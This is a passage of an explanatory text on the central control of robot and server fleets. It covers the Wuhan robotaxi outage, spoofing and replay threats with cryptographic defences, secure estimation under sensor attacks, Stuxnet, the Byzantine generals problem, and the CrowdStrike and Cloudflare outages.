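The other case involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Shortly before 9 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving calls about driverless cars stopped in the road. A traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes how some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media reported that some people were stuck for nearly two hours, but police recorded no injuries.

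The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", which doesn't distinguish between a broken link, a fault in the centre and a fault in the cars. Other explanations have weaker support:

- **A lost link.** An automated message in one car blamed a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, and a professor quoted there also thought a communication breakdown more likely. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) asserts that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped under their fallback rule, but it cites no official finding.
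- **A deliberate order.** Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who claims that Baidu's engineers told the cars to stop and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* calls this a preliminary finding of the investigation and credits it to Nikkei Asia and Reuters.

If the cars stopped because they lost their link, the fallback rule failed, because it stopped them in dangerous places. If they stopped because the engineers ordered it, the link worked and the cars complied, so the order was at fault, as with the robot that stopped on the tram rails.

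Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The incident is good evidence of what happens when 100 cars stop at once, but without an official finding, it is not good evidence of how often links fail.

### The rules applied to both cities

The table sets out how each fallback rule would probably have worked in the two cities.

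| Rule | Dark junction in San Francisco | Ring road in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Avoids a mistake in crossing, but blocks the junction, possibly for an ambulance | Leaves passengers in fast traffic |
| Continue the last order | Unsafe if the order is only a route, because the car also has to take turns | Could take the car to the next exit, if it could still drive itself |
| Decide locally | Probably adequate at most junctions | Could take the car to the shoulder, if it could still drive itself |

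The condition in the last column matters because a fault in the driving software could have disabled any fallback rule that relied on that software. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that one passenger told a Chinese newspaper his car drove itself to the roadside after nearly two hours. That car could drive again by then, but it may not have been able to earlier.

Stopping on the spot worked badly in both cities. It may be the safest choice for one car on a quiet street, but the problems grow quickly when many cars stop together, which is likely when they all share the same fallback rule. Finding a safe place before stopping would have been better, if the cars were able to.

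Letting the cars decide everything has risks too. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. If, hypothetically, one unaided crossing in 10,000 ended in a collision, 7,000 crossings would have about an even chance of producing at least one. A company might therefore accept some delay to have a person check the doubtful cases.

### What changed afterwards

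Waymo sent all its cars an update with information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. At the March hearing, its representatives said the company had also revised its response to outages and improved staffing for major incidents. According to SFCTA, it also gave its hotline staff more training and began to rank operational problems by urgency. But Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It also did not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which could keep cars away from emergencies.

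From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024, before the blackout, requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews with a human within 30 seconds. After the blackout, the state's motor vehicle department said it was preparing rules for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail. In the same article, two experts, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, wanted further permits to be required for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. The queue gives their proposal some support, since a blackout that is harmless with 50 cars can overwhelm the same operators when there are 900.

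China's response was broader. The industry ministry told local authorities to inspect their road-testing programmes, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Bloomberg then reported a nationwide freeze on new permits, which Reuters could not immediately verify (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reported that the authorities were allowing new robotaxis again by late July.

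Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. That month, it updated its terms of service, which list network failures, power failures and hacking among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, 金融科技日报 reports.

A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June requires cars to be able to respond sensibly with their own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网. The standard should take effect in July 2027, according to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*.

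## Spoofing, man-in-the-middle attacks and what authentication can prove

An attacker can choose which messages to block, whereas a faulty network loses them at random. The attacker may also be able to forge or change messages, so a robot that receives an order has to establish who sent it, and dispatch has to do the same for the reports it receives.

### Five threats to the fleet

*Jamming* blocks a signal with radio noise. If dispatch orders robot 4,117 to stop, the order never gets through. Nobody receives a false message, but dispatch may mistake the silence for an ordinary dead spot.

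*Spoofing* means sending a message or signal made to look as if it came from another source. A thief standing next to the robot might pose as dispatch and send the robot the command "unlock the lid", or pose as the robot and tell dispatch that the parcel has arrived.

In a *replay*, the attacker repeats a genuine message. The thief records the order that unlocked the lid for a customer on Monday and sends it again on Tuesday. Dispatch wrote the order, but for Monday's customer.

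In a *man-in-the-middle attack*, the attacker sits on the link and can read, alter, delay or drop messages while both sides think they are speaking directly to each other. For example, dispatch sends "stop", the attacker changes it to "continue", and dispatch receives the reply "stopped".

A *compromised unit* is one that an attacker has taken over or a fault has caused to misbehave. Its link may work perfectly and it may hold all the right keys, but it can still ignore orders and report anything, true or false.

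The table gives the effect of each threat on the six conditions of control.

| Threat | Conditions it breaks | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The order arrives (3). Reports stop too, so the centre can't learn the situation (1) or check the result (6) | Nobody |
| Spoofed or replayed order | The unit can recognise a genuine order (4) | The unit |
| Spoofed or replayed report | The centre learns the situation (1) and can check the result (6) | The centre |
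| Man in the middle | 1, 3, 4 and 6 | The unit, the centre or both |
| Compromised unit | The unit obeys (5), and 1 and 6 if it sends false reports | The centre |

A robot that accepts every order can't tell genuine orders from forgeries, so it fails the fourth condition. None of these threats directly breaks the second condition, choosing the right order in time, but a centre with false information will often choose the wrong order.

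### Codes, signatures and certificates

The defence that needs the least computation is a *message authentication code*. Dispatch and the robot share a secret key, a long random number. Dispatch puts the order and the key through a formula that produces a short tag, then sends the order and the tag together. The robot repeats the calculation and acts only if the tags match. With a 128-bit tag, a thief who guesses the tag has one chance in 2^128 of being right. A matching tag shows that someone with the key produced exactly this message.

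A valid authentication tag shows that someone with the key produced the message, but not who. If all 10,000 robots share one key, a thief who extracts it from a stolen robot can forge orders to the other 9,999. If each robot instead shares a different key with dispatch, the thief can forge orders only to the stolen robot. But a robot could still have produced the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to an insurer that the order came from dispatch.

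A *digital signature* solves that problem with two keys. Dispatch signs each order with a private key that it keeps secret, and the robots check the signature with a matching public key. A stolen robot contains only the public key, which can't sign orders. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the order and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the content is true, that nobody has stolen the private key, or that the message will arrive.

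A signature also doesn't stop a replay, because Monday's unlock order still has a valid signature on Tuesday. Signed order numbers do stop it, because the robot can ignore a number it has already seen, just as it does when dispatch resends an order. The number shows that the order is new to this robot, but not that it is recent. An attacker on the link could hold back order 58, "cross the tram line now", and deliver it four minutes later.

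A signed expiry time stops a robot from acting on an old order if the robot's clock is right. But many devices set their clocks by satellite navigation, and the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), lists time shifts among the symptoms of satellite spoofing. An attacker who can set the robot's clock back can make an expired order look current.

A robot can avoid relying on the time of day by sending dispatch a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that dispatch includes in the signed order. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a matching nonce shows the signature was made after the nonce. If the order arrives within a second of the robot sending the nonce, measured by the robot's own stopwatch, dispatch signed it less than a second ago. This requires an extra round trip. The nonce also dates only the signature, so a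 freshly signed report can contain an old position.

The robot must also be able to check whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority, that a key belongs to a named holder. With certificates, robots need to store only the authority's key, and dispatch can replace its own key without recalling the fleet. But the authority may have certified the wrong person, or someone may have later stolen the holder's private key. The authority can revoke a certificate, but a robot without a signal can't receive the revocation.

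The attackers behind Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used stolen certificates to put valid signatures on a later version of it. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that this version could then pass as legitimate driver software, so newer versions of Windows did not reject it.

### What an attacker on the link can still do

If orders carry signatures, nonces and expiry times, a man in the middle who has none of the keys can't forge or alter them. He can still drop orders or delay them until they expire, so most of his attempts to deceive a part can now only keep it from receiving valid orders.

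An attacker can still benefit from blocking the link, because losing contact triggers the robot's fallback rule. If the rule is to stop immediately, the attacker can strand the robot on the tram rails by blocking the link as it crosses them. Authentication doesn't prevent this, so the company also needs a fallback rule that is safe even when an attacker chooses when to trigger it.

Attackers can also influence units whose links they haven't touched. In *Mitigation and Resiliency of Multi-Agent Systems Subject to Malicious Cyber Attacks* (2020), Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues simulated six agents that adjust their states to agree with their neighbours. After 30 seconds, an attacker replaced the incoming messages of agents 4, 5 and 6. Agents 1, 2 and 3 still received only genuine messages, but the attacker could steer them through the deceived agents. In one run, all six agreed on a new state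 that the attacker had chosen.

Signatures on the messages to agents 1, 2 and 3 would not have helped, since those messages came from their real neighbours. Signatures on the messages to agents 4, 5 and 6 might have helped, but Taheri and colleagues assume that the attacker can disguise his signals as legitimate. They argue that agents with limited power use the same encryption on every channel, so a weakness in one channel exposes the others. They leave the detection of such attacks to future work. The example is small and linear, but it shows that a company has to protect the links between robots as well as those to dispatch.

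### Remote attestation

A compromised robot still has its genuine keys, so it can sign false reports that pass every check. *Remote attestation* addresses part of this problem by giving dispatch signed proof of which software the robot runs. In the layered version that Birkholz and colleagues describe, it could work like this:

1. When the robot starts, code in read-only memory computes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
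2. That program does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the driving software.
3. Dispatch sends a nonce. A protected part of the robot signs the fingerprints and the nonce with a key that the driving software can't read.
4. A *verifier*, which may be a separate server, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions.
5. Dispatch uses the result to decide what the robot may do.

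A good attestation result shows that the approved software started on a robot with a genuine protected part. It doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, and an attacker might exploit one a minute after the check. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can always change immediately after it produces the evidence. Attestation also doesn't show whether the camera is pointing at a real street or a photograph of one.

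This only works if the protected part and its key are secure. If thieves copy the key at the factory, they can forge evidence for their own software. Encrypting the key on its way into the robot requires another key, which somebody must also have installed securely, and so on. In practice, manufacturers end this regress with physical security, which may be as simple as a locked door.

The distributed parts can also require attestation from the central system. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that equipment in power grids and chemical plants accept commands only from systems that can show they are in an approved state. A robot could similarly require such evidence from the dispatch server before obeying an order to enter a road.

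### False measurements

All these defences protect a message after it is written, but a measurement can be false before then. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If an attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals, robot 4,117 may calculate that it is two streets away from its true position. It then signs the wrong position and sends it to dispatch, which verifies that the report is genuine, recent and unaltered. Both the robot and dispatch now have the wrong position, although nobody has tampered with the link between them.

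Signing the satellite signals would help, but an attacker could still rebroadcast genuine signals after a delay. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a tiny delay shifts the calculated position.

A false position can also break the link itself. Inside GNSS reports that during protests in Iran in January 2026, spoofed satellite navigation signals made Starlink internet terminals lose 30 to 80 per cent of their data packets. Users who switched to Starlink's own position estimates regained their connections.

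Aviation has the best figures on how common such interference is. IATA, the airlines' trade body, estimates that aircraft lost satellite navigation 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (Telangana Today, 2026). Reported jamming incidents rose 67 per cent and spoofing incidents 193 per cent compared with 2023, according to IATA figures in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Rates are much higher in some places. Six European countries reported interference on more than 27 per cent of flights in their region in April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025).

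Counts of reports are weak evidence of a trend, because pilots report only a small share of events. That share was between 2.6 and 8.1 per cent in monitoring data from ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation agency. IATA's estimate of navigation losses, which is based on flight data, also shows a rise, so the increase is more likely to be real. EASA lists 43 regions of airspace, from Helsinki to Delhi, as the main ones affected by interference in the week to 25 November 2026, and marks six of them for spoofing.

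These rates don't apply to robots on a pavement. An aircraft at cruising height can pick up a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away, while buildings and the curve of the Earth shield a robot from most distant transmitters. A small transmitter nearby could still affect every robot in the street.

EASA tells crews to compare the satellite position with navigation aids that don't use satellites. Its analysts look for successive positions that would require a physically impossible speed. Dispatch could likewise flag a robot that appears to move 300 metres in a second. A spoofer who shifts the position gradually would pass that test, but a robot with wheel sensors and a camera might still detect that the satellite position doesn't match their readings.

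### Fewer than half the sensors

How many false sensors can such a comparison tolerate? Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, answer this for linear systems. The state *x*, for example a robot's position and speed, changes in a known way at each step, and *p* sensors measure it:

x(t + 1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

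Here *y* is the list of readings, and *e* is what the attacker adds to them. The attacker can add anything, but only to the same *q* sensors throughout, and the centre doesn't know which ones.

Take any two different starting states, and let *z* be the difference between them. Let S(z) be the number of sensors that would give different readings for the two states at some point during the measurements. The centre can always reconstruct the true state if, and only if,

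S(z) > 2q for every z other than zero.

The proof uses two explanations for the same readings. Suppose four sensors measure a robot's position along a street, and two read 12 metres while the other two read 40. The robot may be at 12 metres with the last two sensors under attack, or at 40 metres with the first two under attack. Both explanations fit the readings, so no calculation can show which is true. If a fifth sensor also reads 12 metres, the robot can be at 40 only if three sensors are under attack. If the centre knows that the attacker controls at most two, it can conclude that the robot is at 12.

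S(z) can't be larger than the total number of sensors, *p*, so the centre can guarantee a correct reconstruction only if the number of sensors under attack, *q*, is less than *p*/2. At best it can tolerate two attacked sensors out of five, or four out of ten.

Many systems tolerate fewer attacks than the maximum. Suppose a robot has five sensors, but only two of them respond to its heading. For two states that differ only in heading, S(z) is 2, so the centre can't correct even one attack. If the two sensors disagree, the centre can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the maximum, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers in *A* and *C* would do so with probability 1. But engineers don't choose those numbers at random, and a compass that doesn't respond to position puts exact zeros in *C*.

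Repeated measurements can help, because two position readings a second apart also give the speed. Measuring for more steps than there are quantities in the state adds no further benefit.

The theorem depends on the number of sensors attacked, but an attacker may be able to deceive several at once. If a robot has three satellite receivers, a wheel sensor and a camera, one counterfeit satellite signal can deceive three of its five sensors. Two satellite receivers, two wheel sensors and a camera would be safer against that attack. Dispatch could also compare reports from neighbouring robots, although there are limits to reaching agreement when some robots may send false reports.

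The model has no noise, and the centre knows exactly how the system behaves. Real sensors are slightly wrong even without an attack, so the centre can mistake a small falsification for ordinary error. But the theorem also allows the robot to be anywhere, whereas a street map can rule out some positions, such as the middle of a canal. The centre may then succeed even when half the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues mention this kind of prior knowledge but do not pursue it.

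A better steering rule doesn't overcome the limit. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any rule can stabilise the system from the attacked readings, the centre can also estimate the state from them. But a local controller can make a unit easier to monitor from outside. If the controller has a secure wired connection to the sensors, engineers can usually choose its steering rule so that a distant supervisor can tolerate the maximum number of attacks on the links.

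The calculations can require a lot of computation. Finding out how many attacks a system with p sensors can tolerate may require checking up to 2^p combinations, or about a billion for 30 sensors. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is also hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies, but it needs a stricter condition to guarantee the right answer. Attacks may also hit *actuators*, the parts such as motors and valves that carry out orders. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that handles attacks on both sensors and actuators, but the number of filters it uses grows exponentially with the number of attacked components.

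### Stuxnet and the operators' screens

At the Natanz uranium enrichment plant, the false readings came from the industrial controllers that operated the valves and motors for thousands of centrifuges. Staff watched the results on screens.

According to Langner, the early version of Stuxnet placed itself inside a controller, between the sensors and the legitimate control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. Meanwhile, it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings and its commands had no effect. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms received the same recording.

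Langner found that the later version of Stuxnet did not use this playback, though many accounts attribute it to Stuxnet as a whole. The later version raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. During these attacks it suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stayed at their last normal values. Since a centrifuge normally runs at constant speed, a frozen display would have looked normal.

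How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* adds that up to a tenth of the centrifuges broke each year anyway, and that staff could replace them quickly. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended and of how a centre can receive normal readings from a process that is going wrong, but weaker evidence of what happened to the centrifuges.

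Signing the controller's reports would not have exposed the playback, because the controller itself produced the false readings and would have signed them. Attestation might have detected the altered software, and a measurement that didn't pass through the controller might have exposed the false readings. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

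Dispatch could test for a recording by ordering a robot, at a random moment, to turn its camera ten degrees. If the picture doesn't shift, dispatch is not watching live footage. Adjusting a valve slightly at Natanz would likewise not have changed the replayed pressures. An attacker with a good enough simulation could fake the expected response, but that is harder than replaying 21 seconds of data.

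### Complete and conditional trust

A centre can trust a unit completely, or give it *conditional trust*, which applies only under conditions such as a recent attestation, a plausible position or little harm if the report is false. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system. In their scheme, a device has no access by default, and a good attestation result may earn it only part of the access it requests.

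A robot can apply conditional trust to its orders too. It might obey "slow down" with only a valid signature, since a false order would delay it by only a few minutes. For "unlock the lid", it could also require the customer's code and confirmation from two different kinds of sensor that it is near the right address. A thief who stole dispatch's key could then slow the fleet down but couldn't open the robots' lids with the key alone.

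A computer that checks a signature in a tenth of a millisecond can check those on the fleet's million daily orders in under two minutes. Checking whether reports are true takes far longer. If a person spends 10 seconds looking at a photograph for each of a million reports, that takes about 2,800 hours a day, or 350 people working eight-hour shifts. At £12 an hour, each check costs about 3p. If a false report costs the company £50, checking saves money only when more than about one report in 1,500 is false.

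The company could check 1 per cent of the reports with a staff of four. A compromised robot that sends five false reports a day would then have about a 5 per cent chance of being caught on any one day, and 95 per cent over two months. Dispatch must choose the reports at random, because an attacker who knows which ones it checks will falsify the others. Two months is too long for lid openings, so dispatch should check all of those.

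Aviation authorities have made a similar choice. Processing the many reports of satellite interference became a burden, so EASA now passes on advice that airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety. Automatic monitoring already gives a fuller picture of jamming. Airlines should still report every case of spoofing, because those reports continue to reveal new effects.

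## When units or the centre are compromised

A compromised robot can report to dispatch that a footbridge is open and report to the robot behind it that the bridge is closed. If it still has its genuine keys, both messages pass authentication. A compromised dispatch centre can likewise send "go" to one robot and "stop" to the next. The uncompromised members then have to act together without knowing which member is sending the conflicting messages.

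### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this into a story about an army. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander, and a traitor can send anything to anyone. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two requirements:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
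2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Lamport borrowed the generals from an older puzzle about two generals with unreliable messengers. In the Byzantine version every message arrives, but some of the generals may be traitors.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. If the lieutenants always retreat, they all do the same thing, but they disobey a loyal commander who orders an attack. If they always follow the commander's orders, they obey a loyal commander, but they act differently from one another when a traitorous commander gives them different orders.

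Suppose robots A and B are carrying a heavy crate, and dispatch orders them to go "forward" or "stop". If one moves while the other stands still, they drop the crate. The messages are unsigned, so a robot can misreport what dispatch told it. However, each robot can identify the sender of any message it receives directly and detect when an expected message is missing.

### Why three are not enough

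With dispatch and two robots, no procedure meets both requirements if even one of the three, including dispatch, may be compromised.

Suppose dispatch tells robot A "forward", and robot B tells A that dispatch said "stop". B may be lying, and an honest dispatch ordered both robots forward. Or dispatch may be compromised and really did tell B to stop. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way in both, and it must go forward in case dispatch is honest.

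B has the opposite problem. Dispatch told it "stop", but A reports that dispatch said "forward". For all B knows, A is lying and dispatch is honest, so B must stop. If dispatch is the compromised one, both robots are honest, and they drop the crate because A goes forward while B stops.

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The obvious gap is that the robots might exchange many more messages before acting. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had already closed it with a rigorous proof in 1980, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt published a simpler one in 1986. Suppose a procedure without random choices did work for three, however many messages it used. Install it on six computers, two playing dispatch, two playing A and two playing B, and connect them in a ring:

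dispatch 1 – A1 – B1 – dispatch 2 – A2 – B2 – back to dispatch 1

Every computer has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as its program requires. Dispatch 1 sends the order "forward" and dispatch 2 sends "stop".

- Dispatch 1 and A1 receive the messages they would get in a group of three where B is compromised and imitates the other four computers. Dispatch is honest in that group, so A1 must go forward.
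- B1 and dispatch 2 receive the messages they would get if A were compromised, so B1 must stop.
- A1 and B1 receive the messages they would get if dispatch were compromised, so they must do the same thing.

No procedure can produce all three results, so none works for three members.

### Four members, worked by hand

A third robot, C, makes the problem solvable. The procedure has three steps:

1. Dispatch sends its order to each robot.
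2. Each robot tells the other two what it received.
3. Each robot follows the majority of the three orders it now has. It counts a missing message as "stop".

In the first two rows of the table, C is compromised and falsely reports that dispatch told it to stop. In the last three rows, dispatch is compromised and sends A a different order from the one it sends B and C.

| Compromised | Robot | Order from dispatch | Reports from the other robots | Majority |
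|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | forward | B: forward, C: stop | forward |
| C | B | forward | A: forward, C: stop | forward |
| Dispatch | A | forward | B: stop, C: stop | stop |
| Dispatch | B | stop | A: forward, C: stop | stop |
| Dispatch | C | stop | A: forward, B: stop | stop |

When C lies, A and B each have two true copies of the order and one false one, so the majority is correct. When dispatch lies, all three robots are honest, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same majority, whatever dispatch sent.

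Robot A stops in the third row even though dispatch, the central system, ordered it forward. The procedure protects the crate by letting the robots override dispatch's orders. Dispatch therefore lacks full control if the order may have been meant to move A alone.

### Ten members for three traitors

In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, including the commander. Three traitors therefore require a group of ten.

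Nine members are too few to cope with three traitors because three members are too few to cope with one. Suppose a procedure let nine members cope with three traitors. Three computers could then each simulate three of the nine members. A compromised computer would corrupt only its own three simulated members, which the procedure could handle, and the two honest computers could copy what their simulated members did. Three computers would then be able to cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

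Lamport and colleagues show that ten members are enough to cope with three traitors, using a longer version of the four-member procedure. Members also relay what others say they have heard, and take a majority at every level of relaying. With *m* traitors this takes *m* + 1 rounds of messages, and no procedure can guarantee success in fewer. Ten members with three traitors therefore need four rounds, and the last can involve 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages. For three traitors among 10,000 robots, the same formula gives about 10^16. Combining messages would reduce the number, but it would be more sensible for a company to run this procedure among a few servers at the dispatch centre.

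Allowing looser coordination doesn't lower the share of loyal members a group needs. Lamport and colleagues find that even generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another need more than two-thirds of the group to be loyal.

### Signed orders

Signatures remove the two-thirds limit. Robot B can no longer pretend that dispatch told it to stop, because it cannot forge dispatch's signature. If dispatch did sign both orders, A and B discover this when they exchange copies. They then know that dispatch is compromised and follow a default they agreed on beforehand, such as stopping.

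Three members can therefore cope with one traitor. With enough rounds of relaying, the signed procedure works for any number of traitors, so even if eight of ten members are traitors, the other two will still act together.

However, a fleet is protected from its own centre only if its honest members have some links to one another that the centre does not control. If every link runs through dispatch, a compromised dispatch can drop the copies that would expose it. The robots also need a limit on how long messages can take, so that each knows when no further orders can arrive.

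### When every unit gets the same bad order

Units can all agree on a bad order. If dispatch signs "cross the bridge" after the bridge has collapsed, the robots can compare their copies, find that they match, and drive into the river. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures can only ensure that every processor uses the same input, which may be meaningless if the device supplying it is faulty. For important data, they suggest using several separate input devices, such as multiple radars in a missile defence system.

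This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes many units fail at once in the same way. Reliable links and robots that follow every order make it worse. If a tenth of the fleet had missed the order, a thousand robots would still be on dry land. Two technology companies have published detailed accounts of such failures, neither of which involved an attacker.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

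CrowdStrike's security software runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computers. The company releases new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company separately sent out files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour, to respond quickly to new attacks. These files were not released in stages, and customers could not delay them.

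CrowdStrike released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of detection rule, introduced that February, that was defined with 21 inputs although the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last position, so the sensor never read the 21st input. One of the rules in the July file specified a value there. The sensor tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Because the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

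CrowdStrike had several chances to catch this. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard in the 21st position. A program called the Content Validator checked the July file against the definition that listed 21 inputs, so its check contained the same mistake and missed the problem. The sensor didn't check the list's length before reading from it. CrowdStrike decided to release the file based on the validator's result, a stress test from March and four earlier rules of the same type that had worked.

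This order met most of the six conditions for control. The file arrived, it was genuine, and the sensors acted on it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects these files from tampering, but nobody had tampered with this one. The centre chose a harmful order because it was wrong about its own units.

Withdrawing the file only helped computers that had not yet received it. A computer that keeps restarting may never stay up long enough to download a correction, so repairs took much longer than the 78 minutes in which the mistake had spread. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July, ten days after the release. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the fleet was roughly back to normal by 29 July.

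### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors. Among other things, these servers estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot, using a machine-learning model that needs a list of features to use. Cloudflare generates a new list every five minutes and sends it to its whole network to keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the access permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built a list of features for its server software then began to return duplicate entries. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new list had more than 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. (Cloudflare says the list doubled, but an increase from about 60 to more than 200 would more than triple it, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.) From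 about 11:20, people trying to reach many websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, which made the failure more confusing. Every five minutes the query produced a good list or a bad one, depending on whether it ran on an updated part of the database. Cloudflare's system sent either one everywhere, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time. Introducing one step gradually gives little protection if a later step sends the result everywhere.

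Some customers were still on an older version of the server software, which didn't crash. Instead, it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people. The two versions failed in different ways, but both failed because they relied on the same bad list.

Engineers also used central control to end the failure. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new lists, then put an old list into the same distribution queue and forced the servers to restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare could repair its fleet in hours because the failed servers could still receive a file and restart, whereas many of CrowdStrike's customers had computers that could do neither reliably.

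The outage also kept some of Cloudflare's own engineers from the tools they needed, because the company protects its internal systems with its own products, including a login service that failed for most users that day. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

### Safety in exchange for control

Both companies responded by making it harder for the centre to change every unit at once.

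A *staged release* sends an order to a few units first, and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose one update in 1,000 would strand all 10,000 delivery robots, at a cost of £1 million. If dispatch tries each update on 100 robots first, a bad update costs about £10,000. Staging saves £990 per update on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. A routine map update can wait a few hours, but a warning about a collapsed bridge needs to reach every robot immediately.

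A small first stage catches faults that soon affect nearly every unit. The CrowdStrike fault was of this kind because a sensor with the bad file crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows. Rare or slow faults are easier to miss. A fault that affects one robot in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing up among the first 100, and one that takes a day to appear will pass a one-hour trial. The company can use larger stages and longer waits, but these slow the rollout further.

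Staging also protects only the orders that go through it. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually increasing a memory limit on its servers to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An unneeded internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so engineers turned it off through a different system, which applied the change to the whole network at once. The resulting failure affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

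Units can also carry *local refusal rules*, which make them reject some genuine orders. Cloudflare's servers now keep their last working configuration if they can't read a new one. If they have no old one, they either carry on without the feature or stop, depending on which its engineers judged less harmful. CrowdStrike added a check on the length of the list. Cloudflare's servers already had a limit of 200 features before the outage, but their software didn't respond sensibly when a list exceeded it.

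A refusal rule has to identify bad orders correctly. Suppose the robots reject any new map that removes more than a tenth of the city's pavements, because such a map is probably corrupt. If the company then pulls out of a large district, its robots will reject the correct map and keep driving there. The company could let dispatch override the rule, but then an attacker who had taken over dispatch could override it too. The rule also doesn't catch wrong orders that look normal, such as an order to cross a bridge that collapsed ten minutes ago.

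With *independent approval*, an order takes effect only if someone other than its author agrees. The robots could require two signatures for any order to the whole fleet, one from dispatch and one from a separate safety office with its own servers. An attacker would then have to take over both. But dispatch could no longer command the fleet alone, and a slow or compromised safety office could block a good order. If the robots accept any two signatures out of three, no single approver can force through a bad order or block a good one.

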